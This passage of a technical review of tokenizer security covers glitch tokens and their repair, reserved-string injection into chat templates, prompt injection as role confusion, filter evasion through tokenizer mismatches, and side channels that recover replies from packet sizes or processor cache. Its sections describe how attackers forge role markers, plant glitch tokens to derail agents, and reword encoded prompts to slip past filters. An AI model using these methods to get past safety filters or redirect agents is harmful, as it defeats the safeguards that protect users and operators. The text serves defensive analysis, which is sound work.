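| Fails to repeat, spell or count it | 22,026 | 17.2% |

Most of these 22,026 tokens are probably not under-trained in Land and Bartolo's sense. A model receives a word as a single number and learns its spelling only indirectly, so it can know what a word means and still miscount its letters. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80 per cent of each vocabulary passes the counting task, so a failure must relate to the particular token. That is reasonable, but the token's length or language could cause the failure as easily as a lack of training. Across their ten models, 45 per cent of the glitch tokens pass the repetition task.

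Researchers have also looked for faster ways to find glitch tokens. Li and colleagues found that these tokens cluster in the embedding table, and searching the clusters took 73 per cent fewer queries than testing every token. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searches for tokens that make the model most uncertain about what to write next. On average, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it picked were glitch tokens, meaning they failed three different repetition prompts. Both methods need the model's weights, so an attacker with only a tokenizer can't use them.

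### Prevention before release

A vocabulary is easiest to fix before the model is trained on it. Land and Bartolo advise developers to process text the same way for the tokenizer, the model and the finished service, and to train the tokenizer on text representative of the model's training data. They also recommend the decoding and re-encoding check, which catches mistakes made when adding tokens by hand. A short trial training run can then expose under-trained tokens before full training begins.

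The previous section covered capping each source's contribution to the pair counts as a defence against membership inference. The same cap would also help keep strings from a single document out of the vocabulary, as Land and Bartolo suggest. *From Where Words Come* proposes a version of BPE training that considers the repositories behind each merge. The number of repositories was a better warning sign than the number of programming languages.

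### Removal and repair after training

Deleting a glitch token's merge rule after training can break more tokens than it fixes. Tang and colleagues give the example of "rastructure" in Qwen3.8-27B. The tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from that fragment, so without the rule the word splits into three pieces and the model fails on it. Deleting the rules for all the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B fixed 37 per cent of them but broke 9.7 per cent of the normal tokens, raising the share of failing tokens from 17.2 to 18.9 per cent.

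Sun and colleagues avoid this damage by keeping the rules and changing only the result. Their method encodes the text normally, splits any leftover fragments, and merges the pieces again without using fragments. For example, " cor" and "ruptions" become " corruption" and "s". The model needs no retraining because it rarely used the removed tokens. They report better handling of misspelled text and similar overall performance.

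GlitchPatch works in a similar way but chooses a replacement for each glitch token by testing the model. It first lists ways to spell the token using only tokens that passed all three tasks. A quick score picks the eight most promising spellings, and the model tries each one. A spelling must pass one check for each task, and then receives a score from 12 further prompts:

U = fixed/12 − 2 × broken/passed − 0.02 × added/8

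Here "passed" is the number of prompts the model handled correctly with the original token, "fixed" is the number of failing prompts the new spelling corrects, "broken" is the number of passing prompts it makes fail, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the model originally passed four prompts, and a new spelling fixes six, breaks one and adds two tokens. The score is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.005, which is below the required 0.05, so GlitchPatch rejects the spelling. If the spelling broke none, it would score 0.495. The highest-scoring spelling must then pass four more prompts before GlitchPatch stores it as a rule. When the token appears in a user's text, the software replaces its ID with the stored sequence, which decodes to exactly the same text.

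This fixed an average of 85 per cent of glitch tokens in ten models and cut the share of failing tokens from 14.9 to 2.3 per cent. If only repetition failures count, it fixed 82 per cent. Normal tokens tested one at a time never got worse, because the software by design does not touch them. Among 489 benchmark questions in which it replaced a token, five answers became correct and two became wrong.

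The formula makes GlitchPatch leave the worst glitch tokens alone, because "passed" is zero when the model fails all 12 prompts with the original token. These made up only about 0.1 per cent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. Another 5 per cent had no alternative spelling.

Other repairs change the model itself. GlitchCleaner adds trained values amounting to less than 0.1 per cent of the model's size and switches them on only when a glitch token appears. Fan and colleagues report that it repaired 87 per cent of glitch tokens on average, but Tang and colleagues measured 71 per cent using different models and their broader definition of a glitch token. GlitchEdit, an earlier method from Tang's group, blends a bad embedding row with the rows of normal tokens and repaired 58 per cent in the same comparison.

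GlitchPatch also took the least time to set up, at most about two hours on eight specialised chips, but the developer has to repeat the process whenever the model changes. All of these repairs require control over the running model, so a customer of a closed service would have to rely on its developer or avoid the known strings.

### Demonstrated and suggested harm

Garbled responses to these entries are well documented. Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open model with 685 billion parameters, to repeat "ennettuna", and it returned "abcabcabcabc". Li and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model about the game studio Nitrome. When they removed the space before the name, "TheNitrome" became a single token and the model discussed curry instead.

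Such errors can reach other software through the model's reply, for example when a program relies on a product or variable name that the model miscopied. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and put them into sentences to copy, questions about named things, and code to complete. Average accuracy was 45 per cent, and GlitchPatch raised it to 68 per cent. The tests covered only the model's replies and included no matching score for normal tokens, so they do not show how often a working system would break.

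Ordinary users seem to run little risk. Only 1.9 per cent of the benchmark questions contained a glitch token even by the broad definition, though the figure for coding problems was 7.6 per cent. Repairing the tokens hardly changed the scores. But an attacker can insert a glitch token deliberately. Land and Bartolo warn about agents, which are models that fetch and act on outside material. An attacker could put a glitch token on a web page to make an agent misread the page or stop early. This is a plausible extension of the test results, but neither Land and Bartolo nor Tang and colleagues tested it on an agent.

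The evidence on safety training is mixed. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that glitch tokens can lead models to give unsafe replies, and they informed nine developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In the GlitchPatch experiments, repair reduced the rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests containing random glitch tokens from 23.4 to 6.1 per cent. The repair left the text unchanged, so the tokens probably caused much of the difference. Tang and colleagues give no rate for the same requests without the glitch strings, which would show how much the strings added.

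Lists of glitch tokens go out of date when a developer changes its tokenizer, as happened with Claude 3, but the underlying problem has outlasted those lists. Tang and colleagues found failures in Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7-Flash. They did not repeat Land and Bartolo's strict test, so it is unclear whether severely under-trained tokens have become rarer. For GPT-6, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, they cite only forum posts. The GPT-6 post is a bug report about endless repetition, which can have other causes.

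GPT-5 is easier to investigate than the other two because OpenAI's open gpt-oss models share its text vocabulary. An attacker could run the embedding test on gpt-oss offline and get a list of candidates for GPT-5 without OpenAI's knowledge. The attacker would still have to send the candidates to GPT-5 to find out which ones work, and OpenAI could log those attempts.

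## Special tokens, text filters and input sanitisation

Finding glitch tokens in GPT-5 eventually requires querying the model, but an attacker can work largely offline to study weaknesses in the software that prepares text for a model. A public tokenizer lets them check an input's exact tokens and length before sending anything. The tokenizer's files do not show what else the service does to the text, such as deleting certain strings, so the attacker's predictions are reliable only where the service runs the same steps as the attacker.

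Input sanitisation means checking, normalising or rejecting text before it reaches the model. It must handle user text that contains reserved strings, filters that process text differently from the model, and short inputs that need a lot of computation.

### Reserved strings in user text

Each special token has a written form, usually a word or two inside unusual punctuation. A public tokenizer's files list these forms, and anyone can type one into a message. The tokenizer can encode it either as the special token or as ordinary text.

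Comments in tiktoken's source code show both results for GPT-2's end-of-text marker. (GeneNetwork, a genetics project, hosts a copy.) The marker is written as "endoftext" with an angle bracket and a vertical bar on each side, 13 characters in all.

| Treatment | Token IDs | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Special token | 50256 | One token that marks the end of a text |
| Ordinary text | 27, 91, 437, 1659, 5239, 91, 29 | A bracket, a bar, "end", "of", "text", a bar and a bracket |

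The two versions look identical on screen but correspond to different rows of the embedding table. If the string came from a user, the first version is a mistake because it treats data as structure. Willison (2024) gives a similar example from Microsoft's Phi-3, where the string that opens the assistant's turn can be encoded as either one special token or six ordinary ones. A user who could insert that special token could make part of a message look like the model's own reply.

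The remedy is to encode user text with special tokens disabled. Whether a developer has to ask for this depends on the software.

| Software and setting | Result for a reserved string in user text |
|---|---|
| tiktoken, default | An error, and no tokens |
| tiktoken, `encode_ordinary` | Ordinary tokens |
| tiktoken, all special tokens allowed | A special token |
| Hugging Face tokenizer, default | A special token |
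| Hugging Face tokenizer, `split_special_tokens` on | Ordinary tokens |

The tiktoken default is safe, but an application that does not handle the error will fail on any document that contains a reserved string, even a harmless article about tokenizers. The first workaround listed in the error message is to encode the string as a special token, which is wrong for user text. The machine-learning library PyTorch correctly allows no special tokens and turns the error off. Developers also need to keep user text away from tiktoken's function for encoding a single token, which converts reserved strings without any check.

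The default in Hugging Face's software is riskier because it silently converts reserved strings in the text into special tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers*, the software keeps these strings whole unless a developer turns on `split_special_tokens`. Hugging Face added that setting in August 2023, but it is still off by default in version 5.8.1. A similarly named setting, `add_special_tokens`, controls whether the software adds markers of its own, such as one at the start of the text. Turning it off doesn't stop reserved strings in the text from becoming special tokens, though a developer might expect it to.

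Karpathy's *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* shows both effects in Llama 3's tokenizer. With the default settings, the tokenizer added a start marker, token 128000, and converted an end marker written in the text to token 128001. Karpathy recommends turning off the automatic markers, turning on splitting, and adding the real markers separately in code. He guessed in 2024 that around half of existing code had bugs related to this. Nobody has checked that figure, but such bugs are easy to miss because the default settings give no warning.

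Chat templates are a likely place for the mistake. Both Karpathy and Willison thought that Hugging Face's template function probably handles reserved strings correctly, but neither had confirmed it. The function may not, because a template joins the markers and the user's message into one text. If the software then encodes that text all at once, it cannot distinguish a marker that the template added from one that the user typed. Turning on splitting at that stage would break up the genuine markers too. It is safer to encode each message separately with splitting on and then insert the markers by ID. A developer can test an application by sending it a message that contains a reserved string and inspecting the resulting IDs.

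These bugs have affected working systems, and the harm can go beyond a confused reply. At the Black Hat Europe security conference, Ding (2025), in *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, reported that reserved strings in user text crashed open-source software for running models. In one case the whole engine stopped, and in another the service failed only for the user who sent the text. Ding also lists affected commercial platforms, including Microsoft Azure and Google Vertex AI, and calls the problem universal, though a list of affected products is not enough to establish that.

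A model's output needs the same care. In 2023, Carlini's *little bobby endoftext* reported that ChatGPT ignored the end-of-text string when a user typed it but stopped writing when the model produced it. If an application pasted a stranger's text into a prompt and the model repeated the string from that text, the stranger could cut the reply short. Carlini could only guess at the cause. A service can avoid the problem by stopping only when the model produces the special token's ID, because a model that is quoting the string can spell it with ordinary tokens.

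### Roles that models infer from style

Safe encoding protects the markers, but the model may still ignore them. In a prompt injection attack, the model follows instructions contained in text from an untrusted source, such as a web page. The text does not need to include a reserved string.

*Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), by Austria's computer emergency response team CERT.at, compares this with SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as a command. Programmers solved that problem with prepared statements, which send the command and the visitor's text separately. CERT.at knows of no equivalent for language models. Inserting markers by ID comes close, since no user text can become a marker, but the text between the markers is still plain language, in which almost any sentence can be an instruction.

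Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers affect a model's internal processing. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for five roles: system instructions, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer, and output from a tool such as a web browser. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the role from the model's internal values. Every role had the same passages, so the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

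The team applied the probes to 200 real conversations in each of four open models. When they relabelled users' messages as tool output, the probes still gave the user role a probability of 76 to 88 per cent and the tool role at most 20 per cent. In a closer study of one model, the probes scored text in the style of the model's reasoning as 85 per cent reasoning when it had the correct markers, 83 per cent when it had none, and 85 per cent when the markers assigned it to the user.

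The probe scores also predicted whether models obeyed planted commands. In 1,000 trials, an agent summarised a web page containing the same planted command, introduced in different ways. The agent obeyed it 2 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70 per cent in the group with the highest. Some introductions may have been more persuasive than others, so this does not prove that confusion about roles caused the whole difference.

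Tool markers had some effect in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, although they conclude that a model cannot distinguish sounding like a role from having it. The markers raised the probability of the tool role to between 9 and 20 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent or less under user markers for most of the models. The probes covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate roles better.

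Special-token handling is worth doing because it prevents forged markers and crashes with almost no overhead, but developers should not expect it to stop prompt injection. To limit the damage from persuasive text, CERT.at recommends restricting what an agent can do. For example, a service could let an agent propose a calendar entry after reading an email, but not delete appointments.

### Filters that read different text from the model

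Many services use a filter, often a smaller language model, to decide whether to pass a message to the main model. The filter may have its own tokenizer and normalisation rules. For example, a filter built on the lowercase version of BERT would treat "résumé" and "resume" as the same word, while GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps the accents. The difference is harmless in this case, but it means the filter checks a different text from the one the main model receives. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) reports that, in published tests, filters misread some altered inputs that the models behind them could still interpret. If both tokenizers are public, an attacker can compare their output offline.

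Unicode normalisation removes some of these differences. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several ways to write the same thing. An "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent. The two look the same, but the first takes two bytes and the second three, so a tokenizer that works on bytes may split them differently. The normalisation form NFC converts both to the single character. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones. However, it turns "x²" into "x2", so a service that handles mathematics may have to use NFC instead.

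Neither form removes characters that are normally invisible. CERT.at includes one group of these, called tag characters, in its list of prompt injection techniques. Some invisible characters also have legitimate uses. The emoji for the Scottish flag contains tag characters, and Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters apart. A service that deletes invisible characters therefore needs a list of permitted uses, or it will damage some ordinary text.

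The service should normalise the text once, filter the result and give the model exactly that text. If it filters first and normalises afterwards, the model can receive something that the filter never checked.

A function in the software library realizar inserts an invisible space after the opening bracket of reserved strings so that the tokenizer no longer recognises them. A later step that deleted invisible characters would restore the reserved strings. The function also changes only strings that start with `<|`, so it would miss special tokens written without the vertical bar. Encoding user text with special tokens disabled avoids both problems and leaves the text unchanged.

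Normalisation works on text, but a service may also accept token IDs from a customer's program. Different ID sequences can spell the same text. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, "unhug" normally becomes "un" and "hug", but the five separate letters spell it too. A filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish these sequences, although the model receives different input. The service can remove the difference by re-tokenising the input, that is, decoding the IDs to text and encoding that text again with the model's tokenizer. If it disables special tokens when re-encoding, any special token IDs the customer supplied also become ordinary characters.

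As a final check, the service can decode the IDs it is about to give the model and compare the result with the text the filter approved. This works only for tokenizers that preserve text exactly, which rules out BERT's.

These steps ensure that the filter and the model start from the same text, but the two may still split it differently. Building the filter with the model's own tokenizer would remove that difference. The filter could still misjudge text that the model interprets correctly because, as Zychlinski and Kainan point out, it may have been trained on different data. Sharing a tokenizer also would not improve how the model handles under-trained tokens.

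### Inputs that cost more than their length suggests

The computation needed to run a model depends on the number of tokens, which varies widely for texts of the same length. Zychlinski and Kainan give an example of a 613-character text that takes 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer. When they shifted every letter three places along the alphabet, the length stayed the same but the count rose to 294. A service that limits only characters or requests could therefore have to process more than twice as many tokens as expected. With a public tokenizer, anyone can look for text that produces many tokens for its length without sending any of it to the service.

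A service has to tokenise text before it can enforce a token limit, and tokenising can itself be slow. Suppose a simple BPE program rescans a whole word-like piece each time it looks for the next merge. A piece of 10 letters needs at most 45 comparisons, so ten such pieces need at most 450. An unbroken run of 100 letters can need 4,950, because the work grows with the square of the length. A run of 100,000 letters could need about five billion.

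Better algorithms avoid much of this rescanning. As a further precaution, PyTorch limits how many characters it passes to tiktoken at once and breaks up long runs without spaces. A break can change the tokens on either side of it, but this hardly matters in a run long enough to need one.

A service therefore needs a limit on bytes, which it can check before tokenising, and a limit on tokens, which it checks before running the model. For a tokenizer that works on bytes, the byte limit also caps the number of ordinary tokens, since each contains at least one byte. A text of 20,000 bytes can never produce more than 20,000 ordinary tokens. At the rate of the English example above, it would produce only about 4,200, so the byte limit alone still allows nearly five times the usual number of tokens.

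The service should check the byte limit again after normalisation, which can lengthen a text. For example, NFKC expands one Arabic character that stands for a whole phrase into 18 characters. A character limit is a poor substitute because one character can take up to four bytes.

Token limits also restrict users of some languages more than others. By Somide's figures for o200k_base, a 4,000-token limit allows about 3,300 words of English but only about 450 of Amharic. A developer that changes its tokenizer also has to review the limit, because the same text may produce more tokens, as it does with Claude Opus 4.7.

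### The characters-per-token filter

The high token count of scrambled text can also help a defender. BPE merges common strings into single tokens, so ordinary English splits into fairly long tokens and encoded English into short ones. In the example of 613 characters, the English averages 4.8 characters per token and the shifted version 2.1. Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, propose flagging any prompt whose average falls below a threshold. The service has to tokenise the prompt anyway, so the check adds almost no computation.

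They tested the idea on 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets. They encoded each prompt in five ways, including reversing it and writing it in Base64, a common method for representing files as text. For each of four tokenizers, they chose the threshold that best separated the originals from the encoded copies. (They put the number of copies at 101,844, although five copies of each prompt would make 99,080. The difference barely affects the results.)

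The paper reports accuracy but no separate false-positive rate. That rate can be estimated because each encoding was compared with the same originals. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6 per cent for four of the five encodings. Such different encodings would be unlikely to produce the same number of misses, so nearly all of the errors were probably originals that the filter wrongly flagged. Each comparison had equal numbers of originals and encoded copies, so an overall error rate of 0.4 per cent means that the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8 per cent of the originals. Accuracy was slightly lower for reversed text, and the difference gives an estimate of how many reversed prompts the filter missed.

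| Tokenizer | Threshold | Reported accuracy | Estimated false positives | Estimated misses, reversed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

These estimates reproduce the reported overall accuracy for all four tokenizers, which supports them. If they are correct, the filter detects practically all copies in the other four encodings. The filter also separated the two groups better than perplexity, which requires running a language model to measure how improbable a text is.

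Encoded prompts made up five-sixths of the data behind the results that Zychlinski and Kainan call near-perfect, but such prompts would be much rarer in a real service. If one prompt in a thousand was encoded and the filter wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of the rest, only about one flagged prompt in nine would be encoded. Some of the encoded prompts would be harmless, since people paste Base64 into prompts for ordinary reasons.

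They chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used for testing. With a single threshold and so many examples, this can have improved the results only slightly. A more serious limitation is that all the ordinary prompts were in English and none of the seven datasets was a collection of code.

The sentence "tiktoken is great!" from the first section has 18 characters and six tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer, an average of 3.0 characters per token, so it narrowly passes the filter. The sum "2 + 2 = 4", from the same section, has nine characters and seven tokens, an average of 1.3, so the filter would flag it. Tables of numbers would usually fail too, because this tokenizer puts at most three digits in a token and the separators between numbers lower the average further. Program code is harder to predict because it contains a lot of punctuation, but many common code strings are single tokens,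 since code made up about a third of the tokenizer's training corpus by Hayase and colleagues' estimate. A developer would need to measure false positives on real code before using the filter on a programming assistant.

Somide's token counts give a rough test for other languages. The average word length a text needs to pass, including the space, is the language's tokens per word multiplied by the threshold of 2.92.

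| Language | Tokens per word (o200k_base) | Characters per word needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 3.6 |
| Hausa | 1.64 | 4.8 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 6.6 |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 8.0 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 26.2 |
| Bambara in N'Ko script | 10.86 | 31.7 |

English prompts pass the filter easily. Amharic and N'Ko words are far shorter than 26 characters, so the filter would flag almost every prompt in either. Yoruba prompts would probably fail often because many Yoruba words are short, and Zulu prompts could pass or fail.

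Zychlinski and Kainan found the same problem with Chinese and Arabic and proposed adding GPT-2's tokenizer as a second check. Its vocabulary has few tokens for such scripts, so it often splits one character's bytes across several tokens. When each token is decoded separately, even a token that holds only part of a character produces at least one character. A three-character Chinese greeting becomes six tokens, so the decoded pieces have at least six characters, twice the original length. The ratio of decoded length to original length is 1 for ordinary English, so a higher ratio identifies text to which the threshold should not be applied.

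This prevents false alarms but leaves those scripts without the filter's protection, and Zychlinski and Kainan did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic. It also does not help with Zulu, whose plain Latin letters give a ratio of 1.

An encoded passage inside a longer English prompt may not lower the prompt's average number of characters per token enough for the filter to flag it. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest also calculating the average for every run of five tokens. They show one example but give no error rates. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 996 such runs, so even if the filter wrongly flagged only one run in a thousand, it would average about one false alarm per prompt. A service could send flagged prompts for closer inspection, but rejecting them all at that error rate would block too many legitimate users.

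### Checks that still work when the attacker has the tokenizer

An attacker with a public tokenizer can calculate the average for any prompt offline and reword the prompt until it passes. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test the filter against such an attacker. Keeping the threshold secret would help little, because they have published good thresholds for four tokenizers and an attacker could aim well above all of them. The attacker may not need the tokenizer that the filter uses, since the thresholds differ by less than 10 per cent.

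Other checks do not depend on what the attacker knows.

| Check | Equally effective against an attacker with the tokenizer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding user text with special tokens disabled | Yes | The attacker can read every reserved string, but none becomes a special token |
| Normalising once, then filtering that text | Yes, for keeping the two texts the same | The model receives only text that the filter has checked |
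| Re-tokenisation | Yes | The service replaces any sequence of IDs that the attacker prepared |
| Byte and token limits | Yes | The attacker can reach the limit exactly but cannot exceed it |
| A filter's judgement of the text | No, if the filter's tokenizer is also public | The attacker can search for text that the filter and the model split differently |
| Characters-per-token threshold | No | The attacker can calculate the score before sending anything |

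The checks marked "yes" apply a fixed rule to every input, provided nobody has altered the service's own tokenizer files. The other two judge whether a text looks suspicious, so an attacker benefits from practice. Without the tokenizer, the attacker would have to do more of it on the live service, where the developer could notice a series of similar rejected prompts.

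## Attacks that combine a public tokenizer with other observations

A tokenizer's files can help an attacker interpret other observations of a particular victim, such as the size of an encrypted message, even though the files contain nothing about any user's conversation. If a message carries a single six-byte token from GPT-4o's vocabulary, that token could be " great" but not " is".

Some of these observations come from side channels, such as timing or message size, which reveal something about the data as a by-product of a system's operation. Others come from a service's ordinary replies and settings. The attacks depend on the tokenizer to widely varying degrees, and several work without it.

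### Text from the sizes of encrypted packets

Chat services usually stream a reply, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but adds a fixed amount to each message's length, so anyone who can watch the traffic, such as an internet provider or another user of the same wireless network, can work out the original length. Some services sent each token alone. Others re-sent the whole reply so far with every new token, so an eavesdropper could find the new token's length by subtracting the previous message's length from the current one's.

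If a service streamed "tiktoken is great!" with GPT-4o's tokenizer, an eavesdropper would see the token lengths 1, 3, 4, 3, 6 and 1. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained language models to translate such sequences back into English. Lengths alone leave too many possibilities. For example, there are about 796,000 grammatical ways to complete "She has a ____ and a ____" with a four-letter noun and a five-letter one. A language model can favour the few that make sense in context.

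The tokenizer helps the attacker in two ways. First, most words are tokenised with a leading space, so even "a" has a length of 2 and a token of length 1 is almost always punctuation, which the attacker can use to guess where sentences end. Second, the attacker can tokenise any text offline and calculate its token lengths, which gives unlimited training data without any queries. Weiss and colleagues used replies from about 570,000 published GPT-4 conversations. They trained one model on the opening segment of each reply, roughly a sentence, and another on later segments, with the previous segment as context.

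| Part of the reply | Topic recovered | Very close in meaning | Identical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening segment | 54.5% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Whole reply | 38.0% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

The paper's headline figures of 29 and 55 per cent apply only to opening segments, which are easier to recover because assistants begin with stock phrases. The test for recovering a topic is also lenient. For example, a reconstruction about "weight loss and inflammation" counted as a success when the actual reply said that certain foods help with "mental focus and productivity". On live traffic, the success rate for opening segments ranged from 53 per cent for assistants in OpenAI's marketplace to 18 per cent for its API, which sent tokens in pairs.

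The models trained on GPT-4's replies also worked on Microsoft's Copilot, with a success rate of up to 41 per cent. Weiss and colleagues present this as transfer between assistants, but they list GPT-4 as the model behind Copilot, so the two services probably shared a tokenizer. The result therefore doesn't show how much a wrong tokenizer would hinder the attacker.

An attacker without a public tokenizer could subscribe to the service and record its replies. The attacker's own computer decrypts those replies, which reveals how the service split the text. The attacker would want the replies for training anyway, because the success rate for opening segments fell to about 5 per cent when the team trained on ordinary web pages instead.

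### Topics from packet size and timing

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) attacked similar traffic without the victim's tokenizer. They trained classifiers to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering, from packet sizes and timing, and did not try to recover any text. For each of 28 models, they collected replies to 100 wordings of the question, each asked 100 times, and to up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They used tokenizers only to estimate how many tokens each service put in a packet.

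For 17 of the models, the best classifier's average precision was above 97 per cent. (Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic, here averaged over all detection rates. The paper gives the cut-off as 98 per cent, but only 13 models in its results reach that.)

The researchers also projected these results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, the projection has an eavesdropper finding a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. The test was too small to establish this. At a detection rate of 50 per cent, four models have a projected precision of 10.5 per cent, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce:

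0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) ≈ 0.105

A projected precision of 100 per cent therefore means only that the classifier made no mistakes on a couple of thousand unrelated conversations. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating and point out that an eavesdropper with more training data could do better.

Both teams recommend changing how services send replies. The table gives the average precision for GPT-4o mini before and after three such changes.

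| Change | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random padding to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

These defences were unusually ineffective for GPT-4o mini. For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. But some services that already grouped tokens still leaked information. The attack had an average precision of 99 per cent against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 84 per cent against Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55.

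Padding hides individual tokens better than it hides the length of a whole reply. Suppose a service adds 0 to 31 random bytes to each of 400 tokens, and the reply contains 1,800 bytes of text. An eavesdropper can no longer tell " is" from " great". But the padding will total about 6,200 bytes, typically within 185 bytes, so the eavesdropper can subtract 6,200 and estimate the length of the text to within about 10 per cent. Padding also leaves the timing of the packets unchanged. Sending the complete reply at once would hide both the token lengths and the timing, but users would have to wait for it.

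Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts models, added random padding after the 2024 attack. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of their own attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft used random padding, which the researchers think probably makes the attack impractical for now, though better classifiers could change that. Their results for the 28 models predate the fixes.

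### Text from a processor's cache

Some people run open models on their own computers to keep conversations off the network. In *Detokenization Leaks* (2026), Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues recovered text from such models by observing the step that converts token IDs back into text.

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory. Two programs running on the same processor core share its cache, so one program can measure which parts the other has just used. To display a reply, the software looks up each token ID in a table of strings. The entries for different IDs are in different places in memory, so reading them uses different parts of the cache.

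The cache in this attack has 64 sections. Each section covers 64 bytes of memory, and the pattern repeats every 4,096 bytes. Suppose a computer runs one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which share GPT-4o's text vocabulary, and each table entry takes 32 bytes. If the table starts at section 0, looking up " is" (token 382) uses section 63 and looking up " great" (token 2212) uses section 18. About 3,100 of the 200,000 tokens share each section, so one lookup reveals very little about the token.

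The measurements are noisy, and a classifier given one at a time identified the right token less than 1 per cent of the time. Weiss and colleagues instead sorted the measurements into 64 groups and trained a language model to translate the sequence of groups into text, much as the earlier attack translated packet lengths.

The attacker needs a program on the victim's computer. It can have ordinary user rights, but it must run on the same core as the model's software at the same time, which requires a processor feature called simultaneous multithreading. It must also be able to send prompts to the model to learn how the table is arranged in memory, since the arrangement can change whenever the software restarts. This took 250 unusual prompts and about six minutes, or 7,650 ordinary-looking ones and about three hours. A malicious program with the victim's own permissions could often read saved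 conversations directly, so the attack matters most on systems that isolate programs or users from each other.

The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama 3 on three Intel computers. The two main computers ran Linux. The table gives results for everyday questions with Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. An opening is the first 32 tokens of a reply.

| Test | Judged successful | Identical text |
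|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, desktop, openings | 61.6% | 18.4% |
| Phi-3-mini, desktop, whole replies | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3, desktop, openings | 44.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3, desktop, whole replies | 74.8% | 0.2% |
| Phi-3-mini, newer Intel processor, openings | 38.4% | Not reported |
| Phi-3-mini in a live OpenClaw agent, openings | 30.1% | Not reported |

The success rates make the attack look more accurate than it is. Weiss and colleagues describe the successes as equivalent in meaning, but they instructed the language model judge to accept even partial reconstructions with the same topic, structure or style. It accepted a sentence about "cyanobacteria and fungi" as a reconstruction of one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. Whole replies give more chances for a match, so this leniency could explain why they have higher success rates than openings but almost no identical text.

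In live use with OpenClaw, an agent that can run on a user's own computer, the attack succeeded half as often as in the matching controlled test. Tokens were harder to identify with Llama 3 than with Phi-3-mini, probably because Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large, so more tokens share each section of the cache.

The attacker uses the tokenizer's program code more than its vocabulary. Programs on one computer commonly share one copy of a library's code, so the attacker can detect when the victim's software runs the decoding routine and take the measurement at that moment. In the controlled tests, the team also matched measurements of single tokens to existing text, which required splitting the text as the victim's model would. The live test used recordings of real replies instead. Withholding the tokenizer files would not have been possible, because a computer needs them to run the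 model.

Turning off simultaneous multithreading blocks this attack but can slow a processor by 25 to 35 per cent. Software could also shuffle the table from time to time, although an attacker could learn the new arrangement in another six minutes.

A constant-time lookup would remove the leak at its source by reading the whole table for each token and keeping only the entry it needs. With 128,000 entries of 32 bytes, the software would read about 4 MB per token, or roughly 200 MB a second at 50 tokens a second, which is a light load for a modern computer. Weiss and colleagues did not test this fix. The software would also have to avoid leaks when handling the text after the lookup, since copying a long string touches more memory than copying a short one.

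### Prompts from replies

A reply often repeats much of the question it answers, so someone who sees only the reply can try to work out the prompt. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that writes backwards. Starting from a reply, the model predicts the token that came just before it, then the one before that, until it has produced a whole prompt.

The researchers generated most of the backwards model's training data with the target model, the small chat version of Qwen3. They had the target continue from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, then trained the backwards model on the reversed sequences. They then refined it with 400 real prompts and the target's replies. The tokenizer supplies the starting tokens and lets both models use the same vocabulary.

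The table compares three tests. The last uses an older method built on T5, which has its own tokenizer.

| Model that reconstructs the prompt | Replies from | "Exact" score | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards Qwen | Qwen3 0.6B | 64.8 | 86.1 |
| Backwards Qwen | Llama 2 7B | 17 | 84 |
| T5 (older method) | Qwen3 0.6B | 25.4 | 89.4 |

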